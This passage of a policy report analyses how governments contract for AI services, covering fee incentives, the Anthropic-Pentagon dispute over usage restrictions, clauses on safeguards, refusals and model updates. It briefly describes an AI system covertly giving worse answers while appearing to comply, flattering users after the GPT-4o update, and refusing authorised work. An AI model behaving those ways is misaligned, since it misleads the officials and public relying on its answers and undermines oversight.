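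The laboratory's operator was Los Alamos National Security, a consortium that included Bechtel and the University of California. It could have earned $63.4 million for the year, but the department found a first-degree failure and paid it $6.25 million. The operator also lost a year of its contract. Physics Today's *NNSA cuts funding for LANL contractor* (2015) reported that the contract would now end in October 2017. At the same maximum fee, the operator could have earned about $63 million in the lost year, which is more than the fee cut.

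Before the cut, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees the weapons laboratories, had evaluated the operator in its *Los Alamos National Security, LLC Fiscal Year 2014 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2014). NNSA rated the weapons work "Very Good" and noted that the laboratory had completed all 127 of its main weapons milestones, although the two sides had renegotiated one. It rated operations "Unsatisfactory" because of the waste accident and other problems. Holmström and Milgrom's theory predicts this pattern of success on countable milestones and failure in everyday care. The pattern doesn't prove that the milestones caused the failure, since a laboratory can pack waste badly for reasons unrelated to its fee.

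The $57 million cut was unusually large, but it was less than 4% of what the damage cost the government. The Center for Public Integrity's *Light penalties and lax oversight encourage weak safety culture* (2017), a journalistic investigation of the weapons laboratories, put that cost at $1.5 billion by then.

Safety at Los Alamos did not clearly improve in the following year. NNSA's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Fiscal Year 2015 Performance Evaluation Report (PER)* (2015) describes a "substantial negative trend in events" that ended with an electrical explosion that severely injured a worker. But the report also records progress on injury rates and the restart of several plutonium operations, and NNSA raised its rating for operations to "Satisfactory". James Conca, a nuclear waste specialist, had argued that one person made a terrible mistake and that taking the laboratory's profit would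 fix nothing. One year is too short to show whether taking the profit helped, because repairing a safety system takes time.

The longer history is not encouraging. NNSA had already cut the University of California's fee heavily for safety and security failures at Los Alamos (NNSA 2005). The consortium that took over in 2006 could earn much higher fees, but it had a serious accident eight years later. According to the trade journalist Todd Jacobson, the higher fees were meant to reflect the difficulty of fixing the laboratory's problems. The investigation by the Center for Public Integrity found that operators at the weapons sites collected 86% of their maximum profit over a decade, and that Los Alamos, the lowest of the eight, still collected 78%. Enforcement notices at these sites rose from 5 in 2013 to 16 in 2015, though NNSA's top safety official pointed out that such notices often come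 several years after the events.

A likely reason is that operators didn't expect to lose much. An internal Sandia document from 2010, which the investigators obtained, dismissed the idea that contractors work harder when their fee is at risk: "we just don't operate that way". Officials also gave up some of their leverage in 2012. Livermore and Los Alamos both scored below the 80% they needed for an automatic extra year on their contracts, but NNSA granted it anyway. NNSA also had few people to check the work. Each of its procurement employees was responsible for about $287 million of contracts, 31 times the federal average.

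Gregory Friedman, the department's inspector general until 2015, considered the threat of giving the contract to someone else far more powerful than any fee. The department eventually carried out that threat at Los Alamos, where Triad won the contract in June 2018. The contract now runs to October 2028, according to GovCon Wire's *NNSA Extends Triad National Security's Los Alamos Lab O&M Contract Period*. But the University of California is also a partner in Triad, so one of the organizations that lost the contract kept part of the business. Robbins (2024), in *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee Determination*, gave Triad 91%, and for 2025 Triad received a "Very Good" rating, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025*.

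This history suggests that a large fee cut in an AI contract is useful as a signal but can't be the main protection against disaster. The threat of replacement is stronger if the authority could hire another developer, but an AI developer is harder to replace than a laboratory operator.

### When there is no fee to withhold

These devices depend on the authority paying a substantial fee. In August and September 2025, GSA announced several deals that supplied AI to federal agencies for almost nothing. OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google charged 47 cents per agency, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, charged 42 cents.

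These offers were temporary. GSA ended its deal with Anthropic in early 2026, during the company's dispute with the Pentagon. On the terms announced, OpenAI's price lasted until August 2026, Google's lasts until the end of 2026 and xAI's until March 2027. Unless the companies extend the offers, agencies have to negotiate new prices after their staff have built the systems into their work.

While the low price lasts, the largest possible deduction is $1. GSA's new standard clause would not help much either, because it caps removal costs at 25%, which is 25 cents on a $1 order.

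The agency still has some leverage, because a company that gives its product away presumably hopes to sell it later. Suppose a supplier has a 30% chance of winning a five-year contract that would earn it $60 million, and a serious failure during the trial would reduce that chance to 10%. The failure would cost it $12 million on average, four times the cap in the ministry's contract. But the agency has this leverage only while it could realistically choose another supplier, and each month of free use makes switching harder. An agency should therefore negotiate the later price and performance terms before it accepts the trial. Even if the model is free, it could also pay a proper fee for monitoring and support, so that it has a payment to deduct from.

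### Insurance, bonds and deferred fees

An authority can also try to increase the amount at stake through insurance. Insurance makes it more likely that somebody will have the money to pay for an accident, but it can make the developer less careful, since the insurer bears the loss. The effect depends on what the insurer can observe. In the example of the skipped safety check, a policy covering the full $500 million would cost at least $0.5 million a month with the check and $1.5 million without it. If the insurer inspects the developer and adjusts the premium, skipping the check saves $0.5 million but raises the premium by $1 million, so the developer will keep the check. If the insurer charges the same premium either way, the premium gives the developer no reason to keep it. Insurers have few past AI accidents to use in estimating the probability of a loss, so they may charge far more or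 exclude the largest losses.

A performance bond or letter of credit is a promise by an insurer or bank to pay the authority if the contractor fails to meet its obligations. The insurer or bank then recovers the money from the contractor, so the contractor still has a reason to be careful. Guiny and colleagues describe how highway operators use letters of credit, or cash held by a third party, to guarantee the condition of a road at the end of the contract. In the ministry's case, a $250 million letter of credit would cover the penalty needed to deter the developer from skipping the check. If the bank charged 1.5% a year, the letter would cost $3.75 million annually, nearly a third of the developer's profit. The developer would probably add this to its price, raising the ministry's bill by about 3%, which seems reasonable for a system that could do $500 million of damage. The contract would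 also have to make the developer liable for losses of that size, because a letter of credit only secures a debt that the contract creates. A smaller developer might not find a bank willing to issue such a letter.

Deferred fees, which need no bank, let the ministry withhold part of each payment and release it later if no serious problem has emerged. If it withheld 20% of the developer's profit, it would hold $12 million by the end of the five years. Even if it withheld the whole $60 million profit, the extra accident risk from skipping the check would cost the developer only $120,000 a month on average, much less than the $500,000 a month it would save. Deferral is better suited to errors that take time to appear, such as benefit decisions that claimants overturn on appeal a year or two later. The developer will want compensation for the delay. The contract also has to set a date and a test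 for release, or the ministry could hold the money indefinitely.

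## Settling who decides how the system is used

A contract can set a standard for the service, and a penalty for missing it, without settling what officials may use the system for. Developers usually handle this with usage restrictions, which are contract terms or built-in safeguards that rule out certain uses. In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its restrictions from a service that was already running. The dispute that followed shows what can go wrong when the two sides disagree about who decides how the system is used.

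### The Pentagon contract

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. In July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history, most of it undisputed, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

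Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. It always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

These restrictions were only promises by the customer. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, or alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A monitoring program gave each request a risk score, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic could not see the scores. If officials had broken the terms, the company might never have found out.

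In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made the demand general policy in a memo requiring "any lawful use" wording in every contract for AI services. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) reports that the memo gave officials 180 days to add the wording and also told them to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military work. Tillipman thinks this second instruction covers safeguards built into a model as well as contract terms.

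Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, spent the winter exchanging draft clauses. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the government, or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

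The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the designation implies that Claude is too risky to use, while invoking the Act implies that the government needs it. Hegseth chose the designation, so the courts did not have to decide whether the Act can force a developer to serve the government on terms it rejects. The threat to use the Act still matters for other contracts, because a developer will trust written terms less and technical controls more if a government can override a restriction by decree.

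### The designation

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. In the same post he said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within a week the Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies had begun removing Claude.

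Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on two laws. One lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might sabotage or subvert them. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In a four-page memo giving the reasons for the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that the demand he meant came from a December meeting, where Anthropic had offered to allow exceptions to its two restrictions. By his account, the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time for permission.

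The objection to that procedure is reasonable, since no military planner would want an operation to depend on a supplier being reachable by phone. The designation is harder to reconcile with what Michael did next. On 4 March he thanked Amodei for a quick redraft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in San Francisco and the other before the federal appeals court in Washington. Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which blocked the government's measures while the case continued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government no longer argued that Anthropic could access its models after delivering them, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, which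 it linked to the company's criticism in the press.

Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for protected speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law on supply chain risks allowed. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that she thought the company could easily have corrected the Pentagon's misunderstanding of how its technology worked. She struck down the designation, made the injunction permanent and refused to delay the order even briefly, according to The National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

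The Washington court, however, refused in April to suspend the second designation, citing the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law doesn't cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC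 News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

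For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in defence work, but it can't stop them from doing other business with Anthropic. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and the Federal Communications Commission ordered it in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues*.

The two rulings are more compatible on the technology than they seem. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter a model after delivery, while Katsas pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude before delivery. Both can be true, because the developer can't change a delivered model but also makes the next one. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before approving it, and Lin noted that the government's record doesn't explain why those tests would miss a hidden restriction.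 Government lawyers argued at a July hearing that AI models are too enormous and opaque for the department to evaluate like hardware, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Tests do miss rare behaviour, but this concern applies to every developer's models.

If the appeals ruling stands, it may also lead some other developers to describe their restrictions vaguely or not at all, because describing them openly would give the government evidence for a designation.

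### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was rushed. Tillipman, the procurement scholar who commented on GSA's standard clause, analysed the published extracts of the agreement in March. OpenAI had not released the full text or said what kind of contract it was.

The agreement allows any lawful use but limits surveillance and autonomous weapons by referring to existing laws and Pentagon policies, which OpenAI says apply "as they exist today". If OpenAI is right about that wording, the contract's limits would stay the same even if the Pentagon later relaxed its policies. After a user boycott and an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees, Altman published an amendment on 2 March providing that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance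 of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws. OpenAI also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

Tillipman objects to two phrases in the amendment. "Consistent with applicable laws" could mean that the ban extends only as far as the law already does, and the Pentagon would normally be the first to interpret that law. The word "intentionally" could exempt information that the system produces as a by-product. If an analyst asks the system to map a foreign suspect's contacts and the answer includes profiles of 200 Americans, the Pentagon could argue that nobody broke the rule because the analyst didn't set out to monitor them. The published wording doesn't define domestic surveillance, which leaves room for that argument.

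OpenAI mainly answers this criticism by saying it kept technical controls, which it calls its safety stack. It says its models run only in the cloud, it controls access and monitoring, and employees with security clearances take part. It can also run and update classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and answers, to verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, by its own account |
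|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, consistent with applicable laws |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | Limits in existing law and Pentagon policy |
| Can the developer see how the system is used? | No | Yes |
| Can the developer block a use after delivery? | No | Yes, through its classifiers |

Anthropic had no way to enforce its strict terms, while OpenAI has looser terms but can enforce its own reading of them. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost its place. OpenAI's arrangement could protect the public better in practice if the company is willing to use its controls against a customer it wants to keep.

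The published terms don't settle what happens if a classifier blocks something lawful. As Tillipman reads Hegseth's memo, the Pentagon would expect to get its way. Altman told employees they don't get to make operational decisions. He hoped the government would tolerate the safety stack if OpenAI's models were the best, but he expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the Pentagon wanted.

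### Why the government should decide

Voters can remove a government that misuses AI, but they have no say in who runs an AI company. Legislatures pass laws on surveillance and the use of force after public debate, and courts can enforce them. A developer writes its usage policy in private and can change it when it gets a new chief executive or investor. People who admire Anthropic's two restrictions might object if a company whose values they dislike had the same power. For example, a developer that disapproved of a new welfare law passed by parliament could refuse to let the benefits ministry's system apply it.

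A developer also knows little about the situation officials are acting in, and it may not have seen the secret intelligence behind an operation. Companies that sell aircraft to the military don't approve each mission. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court's majority worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. A government that buys from several developers would also have to follow several sets of private rules, and one system might refuse an action that another performed.

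Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. The court record shows a narrower demand, since Anthropic had never used its restrictions to object to a particular operation. But a veto gives a company influence even if the company never uses it, because officials will plan around it.

### Why a developer may refuse

The opposing argument concerns the word "lawful", because many legal limits on government assume that surveillance takes a lot of work. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to read a year of one person's messages. Doing this for a million people would take about 5,600 full-time analysts, so for most of history people didn't need a law to prevent it. With a powerful AI system, a handful of staff could do it, and people would lose that protection without any change in the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing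 law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

A developer also knows how its model fails. Amodei wrote to Michael in January that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of Claude's limits, and that it wasn't second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. A weapon may be formally lawful and still kill the wrong people because its software is unreliable. An engineer can refuse to certify an unsafe bridge without usurping the transport minister's legal power to open it.

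Finally, a company that declines to sell something doesn't stop the customer from buying it elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and the department found one within hours.

This last argument is weaker when developers face little competition. If one developer has a capability that nobody else can match, its refusal comes close to a veto. If all the leading developers adopted the same restriction, they would set a national rule that no legislature had passed. The government's argument has a similar weakness, because elections and courts can restrain only the uses that voters and judges hear about, and military and intelligence uses are often secret.

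Anthropic made two different kinds of objection. Its objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability, so tests can at least partly settle it, and it should lapse if the model improves enough. Its objection to mass surveillance was mainly about rights, which tests can't settle. A developer with an objection of principle should probably state it before signing and turn down the work if the authority disagrees. It has a weaker claim to add such an objection halfway through a contract, when the public already depends on the service. An authority also has a weaker claim if it signs a contract with restrictions and then demands their removal, as the Pentagon did.

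### Policy made one contract at a time

Tillipman thinks both sides are wrong to argue over these limits in contract negotiations. She calls the American approach "regulation by contract" and considers it inadequate for domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and intelligence oversight. Because a contract binds only its parties, the government can respond to one developer's strict limit by hiring another, and the limit protects nobody. The public has no part in the negotiation and may never see the terms. The terms can also change quickly, as when Altman rewrote the surveillance rules in a post on X.

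Enforcement is the other weakness. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company that objects to how the government uses its product normally has to continue working and claim compensation afterwards. If it objected to surveillance, that surveillance has already happened by the time it wins. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement was instead an Other Transaction agreement, which falls outside the main federal purchasing rules. The usual disputes law doesn't apply to these agreements, so the parties have only the dispute procedures they negotiated.

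A developer also cannot count on being able to withdraw. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use its powers to keep the system until it had a replacement if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. Claude also reached some classified networks through a product made by the software company Palantir. In such cases, the terms that matter may be in an agreement between two companies, and neither the authority's contract nor the developer's own agreement with the government covers the whole arrangement.

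Her argument is convincing for questions that affect the whole country. A legislature should decide whether the state may use AI to monitor its citizens, and the answer shouldn't depend on which company won a tender. The argument is weaker as advice to an official who has to sign a contract next month. Leaving out usage terms would not make Congress act, and in the meantime the government would decide alone what is lawful. Contract terms can also cover details that a statute would never reach, such as whether a fraud check may use a claimant's photographs. An authority should therefore write them carefully but treat them as a supplement to the law, and include a clause that brings them into line when the law changes.

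### Listing the uses

The hypothetical ministry has three main ways to define what its officials may do with the system.

| | What speaks for it | What speaks against it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of permitted uses | Both sides can test each use in advance, and officials can't drift into new ones | Each new use needs the contractor's agreement |
| List of exclusions | Officials can use the system for new work without asking | The parties must foresee every use they want to rule out |
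| Any lawful use | No supplier can obstruct a lawful policy | Nothing protects the public where the law is out of date |

The choice decides who has what Hart and colleagues call residual control, in this case over uses that nobody thought of. A closed list gives that control to the contractor, which can charge for its consent. If a new use would be worth $2 million to the ministry and the two sides split the gain equally, the contractor could ask for $1 million for agreeing, on top of its costs. The ministry can reduce this problem by fixing the price in advance. The contract might require the contractor to accept any new use that passes an agreed safety test and to charge only its costs plus 10%.

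A combination of two lists would probably suit the ministry best. For drafting, translation and other office work, it could allow any use not on a short list of exclusions. For anything that affects a person's benefits, privacy or liberty, it could allow only the uses on a closed list, and add to that list only after testing. This puts the extra work where a mistake would do the most harm. The military would find a closed list harder to accept, because it can't predict what the next war will require.

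The contract's wording should describe what the system does, not what its user intends. If it banned "intentional mass surveillance", the ministry could dispute what counts as "intentional" or "mass". The contract could instead bar the system from compiling information from more than one database about anyone who hasn't claimed a benefit, unless a named senior official approves it in writing. Such profiles are easy to count in the logs. The contract should also cover profiles that the system compiles by accident, for example by requiring the ministry to delete them within seven days and record the incident.

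Restrictions based on reliability need a way to end. If the developer considers the system too unreliable to assess disability claims, the contract can specify a test and the error rate at which the restriction ends. This prevents the developer from extending the restriction indefinitely and the ministry from lifting it before the system passes the test.

### Who can alter the safeguards

A list of uses means little if one side can change what the system refuses without telling the other. The developer trains some refusals into the model's weights, and nobody can remove those quickly, but an engineer can tighten or loosen the filters around the model in minutes.

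If the contractor has sole control, it can respond quickly to problems, such as by blocking an attack that makes the system reveal claimants' records the same night it is found. But it could also tighten a filter because of bad publicity or a change in company policy, and the service the ministry had paid for would stop working. Sole control by the ministry avoids that, but an official under pressure to clear a backlog could switch off the safeguards that slow the work down. The contractor's name would also be attached to a system it no longer controlled.

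The ministry could require both sides to approve any loosening of the safeguards. The contractor could tighten them alone in an emergency, but it would have to notify the ministry within an hour, and the change would expire after 72 hours unless the ministry agreed to keep it. Every change would go into a log that neither side could edit. This is slower than giving either side sole control, and if an emergency change expired while the contractor still thought the danger was serious, the contractor would have to take the dispute to a third party.

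Exceptions should follow the same approach. Having officials call the developer and wait, as Michael described, gives the developer power when officials most need to act quickly. The parties could instead define emergencies in advance, let a named official authorise an exception on the spot, and require a written explanation the next day, which an independent reviewer would check. The developer could no longer prevent a bad exception, so the contract might list a few uses for which no exception is allowed.

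### Whether a refusal is a failure

An authority that pays by performance also has to decide how to count the system's refusals. If every refusal counted as a failure, the contractor would lose money whenever the system correctly turned down a forbidden request, and would have a reason to make the system less likely to refuse. But if refusals were never counted, the contractor could let the system reject difficult claims, which cost more to process, and still collect its full fee.

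Suppose the ministry's system declines 600 of 40,000 claims in a month. Officials review them and find that 150 fall under the agreed exclusions and 450 don't. The contractor should lose nothing for the 150. If an official needs half an hour to process each of the other 450 by hand, at $60 an hour, the deduction is $13,500. Both sides should agree beforehand on sample requests to compare with doubtful cases.

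Some refusals result from mistakes in setting up the service. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, used an ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency and other companies to adapt the system to the agency's work, and Lin found no sign that the agency was unhappy with the outcome. A health agency routinely asks questions about dangerous diseases that might look suspicious from an anonymous customer. A contract that waives deductions during the first year gives both sides time to find such cases.

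The appeals court was concerned about models that stop unexpectedly, so the ministry could require the system to announce each refusal, give the reason and pass the case to an official straight away. A system that pretended to comply but deliberately gave a worse answer would be much more dangerous, because officials might rely on that answer. The contract should treat this as a serious breach, even if the system was entitled to refuse the request.

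### Disputes, and what runs in the meantime

The ministry and the contractor will eventually disagree about whether a use is permitted. If the ministry decides, the contractor's restrictions have little force, and if the contractor decides, it has the veto that Hegseth objected to. A court is independent but slow. Lin issued her final ruling almost six months after the designation, even though the case was urgent, and the appeal in Washington was still open in late November.

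A small standing panel could settle disputes faster. The ministry and the contractor would each choose one member when they sign the contract, and those two would choose a chair. All three would need security clearances if the work were secret. The panel would have ten days to decide, and both sides would follow its ruling unless a court overturned it. British law has a similar arrangement for construction disputes, in which an adjudicator normally rules within 28 days and the parties comply even if they later litigate. The panel should interpret the contract and assess technical evidence, but not decide whether a policy is wise, because that would replace one unelected body's veto with another's.

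The contract also needs a rule for those ten days. Suppose the ministry wants to search claimants' bank records for signs of fraud, and the contractor thinks that the contract forbids it. If p is the probability that the contractor is right, H the harm from continuing a forbidden use, and C the cost of delaying a permitted one, the ministry should pause when:

p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a disputed use has probability p of causing $10 million in harm, and pausing it would cost $2 million if it turned out to be harmless. Pausing is then better whenever p is more than one in six. At p = 0.3, continuing has an expected cost of $3 million and pausing $1.4 million. The two sides are unlikely to agree on p during a dispute, so the contract should set the default for each type of use beforehand. New uses that affect people's rights would wait for the panel's decision. Uses that the ministry has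 already tested and relied on would continue, since stopping them could leave people without their benefits.

A military authority would set the defaults differently, because delay can lead to deaths. It might let operations continue on a commander's written order, with a complete log and a rapid review afterwards. Waiting would still be the safer default for the few uses that both sides had excluded outright, such as an attack without a human decision, because no later ruling can undo the harm.

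The default should apply only to the disputed use, whichever default the contract sets. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic concerned two restrictions, but it ended in an order to remove Claude from every federal agency, including those that used it only for office work. The ministry's contract could bar both sides from suspending the rest of the service, or threatening to, while the panel considers the case. That clause would not stop a president or prime minister from using powers outside the contract, so the ministry also needs a plan for losing the system altogether.

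## Keeping the system current, secure and ready to hand back

Even if the ministry and its developer never disagree about how the system is used, over five years the developer will replace the model several times, attackers will find new ways in, and most of the officials who wrote the contract will move to other jobs. The contract therefore needs a list of continuing duties that names, for each one, who does the work, who pays and what would prove the work was done. The ministry's list might look like this.

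| Duty | Who does it | Who pays | What proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New versions | Developer | Developer, out of the monthly fee | Dates on which each version went on sale and entered service |
| Repeated testing | Independent tester chosen by the ministry | Developer for tests of its new versions, ministry for the rest | The tester's full report, including failures |
| Security | Whoever runs the computers | Developer up to the agreed level, the state above it | Outside inspections and staged break-ins |
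| Care of data | Developer, on the ministry's instructions | Developer | Access logs and a trial recovery from backup |
| Staff training | Developer for the system, ministry for law and policy | Ministry | Officials' results on claims with planted errors |
| Retirement of old versions | Developer | Developer | An archived copy that runs |
| Deletion or transfer at the end | Developer, with the next operator checking | Developer | The next operator runs the service, and an auditor finds no leftover copies |

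The last column needs the most thought, because weak evidence is easy to produce. An attendance list shows that officials attended a course, but not that they can spot a bad answer. If officials catch 60 of 100 planted errors in January but only 35 a year later, they have probably started to trust the system too much and need more training.

### A five-year contract and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the leader would change about 37 times during a five-year contract.

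A ministry could safely ignore most of those changes, because Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. The rise in the top score is a better guide to what the ministry would miss. Epoch AI puts it at 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a leading model would fall 3.5 points behind if the ministry kept it for 13 weeks, and 14 points behind if the ministry kept it for a year. Fourteen points is more than one and a half times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart and which differ by almost 9 points.

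Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. A ministry that keeps the same closed model for much longer than that may be paying for something no better than a model it could download.

A refresh clause requires the contractor to replace ageing technology during the contract. For office computers, it might require new machines every four years. A deadline alone wouldn't be enough for an AI system, because the developer could meet it with a new model that is cheaper to run but worse at the job. The ministry could require the developer to offer it each new version on the day that version goes on sale to other customers, and require any replacement to do at least as well as the old version on the ministry's own tests.

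Even then, the ministry gets only this developer's best model. Moving to another firm for a seven-week lead would waste money, since the ministry would have to repeat its tests and retrain its staff. But if the developer falls behind for long, the ministry needs a way to leave. A break point provides one. It is a date on which the authority can end the contract without proving that the contractor did anything wrong, though it usually has to give notice and cover costs that the contractor hasn't yet recovered. If the developer spent $12 million setting up the service and expected to recover it evenly over five years, leaving after two years would cost the ministry $7.2 million. That is less than one month's fee. However, a developer that might lose the work after two years may invest less in adapting its system.

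Price benchmarking can adjust the fee as costs fall. An independent firm compares the contractor's price with what others charge, and the fee is cut if the contractor's price is too much higher. PFI contracts often did this for cleaning and catering about every five years, but the ministry's contract would be over by then. Suppose the developer spends $9 million a month, including $4 million on computing, and the cost of producing the same answers halves each year. Under a fixed fee, the developer would gain an extra $147 million over five years, on top of the $60 million profit it expected. With annual benchmarking, the ministry could recover much of this through a lower fee or a more capable model that uses the same amount of computing. However, fair comparisons may be hard to find.

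### Changing versions

Anthropic released four versions of its Claude Opus model between November 2025 and May 2026, at intervals of about ten, ten and six weeks, according to Epoch AI's data. Suppose the ministry's developer is slower and releases a new version every 13 weeks. If the ministry tests each one for four weeks before using it, the public gets an old version 31% of the time. Two weeks of testing would reduce that to 15%. If the developer released a new version every six weeks, four weeks of testing would leave the public on an old version two-thirds of the time, and the ministry would do better to skip some releases.

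Whether the longer test is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to find a serious fault that the first two weeks missed. Suppose each new version is worth $50,000 a week more to the public than the old one, and a serious fault that slipped through would do $2 million of damage. Two extra weeks of testing would then cost the public $100,000 in delayed benefits, so they are worthwhile if the chance of finding such a fault is more than 5%.

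Change control is the procedure for deciding whether to accept a new version. The World Bank's *Sample Public-Private Partnership Agreement*, a template for municipal contracts, has a separate clause for change notices. The parties to an AI contract will use that clause far more often than the parties to a waterworks contract would. The ministry could divide the procedure into four steps.

The ministry should ask for notice of changes to filters, standing instructions and tools, as well as the 30 days' notice of a new model that is in GSA's standard clause.

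**Comparison with the old version.** Both versions process the same 2,000 past claims, for which officials have already agreed on the right answers. The ministry should compare the individual errors as well as the totals, because a version that makes fewer errors overall can still introduce new ones. Suppose the old version makes 40 errors and the new one makes 36, having corrected 24 of the old errors and introduced 20 others. If most of the 20 affect people who applied in a minority language, the ministry should refuse the new version until the developer has fixed the problem.

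In a staged release, the new version handles 5% of live claims for a week, then 25%, then all of them. The ministry processes about 9,200 claims a week. If a hidden fault raised the error rate from 2% to 7%, an immediate full release would cause about 460 extra wrong answers in the first week. A release to 5% of claims would cause about 23, and officials who checked every claim the new version handled would find about 32 errors instead of the usual 9, which is enough to stop the release.

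**Rollback.** The developer keeps the old version ready to run so that the ministry can return to it within an hour. This requires spare computing power for some weeks after each change. The developer also has to save the old filters and instructions, because nobody has tested the old model with the new instructions.

Urgent security fixes can't wait four weeks, so the developer could apply them at once under the emergency rule for tightening safeguards. The ministry would test them afterwards.

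### Freezing a version or updating automatically

An authority could avoid most of this work by using one version for the whole contract. Officials would get to know its weaknesses, and people with identical claims would be more likely to get the same answer in different years. But attackers would have five years to study it. At the current rate, it would also fall about 70 points behind the leading model, or eight times the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Keeping one version is reasonable for a narrow task such as sorting post, where a better model would add little.

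Accepting every update automatically has the opposite problem, because a new version can be worse than the old one. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The company began restoring the earlier version three days later. It explained that its tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company's release checks included no specific test for flattery. In a benefits office, a similar update might make the system agree with whatever an official already suspected about a claimant, and the official would take that agreement as confirmation. The ministry's comparison on past claims could also miss such a change, which is a good reason to let experienced officials try each version and to give their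 doubts some weight.

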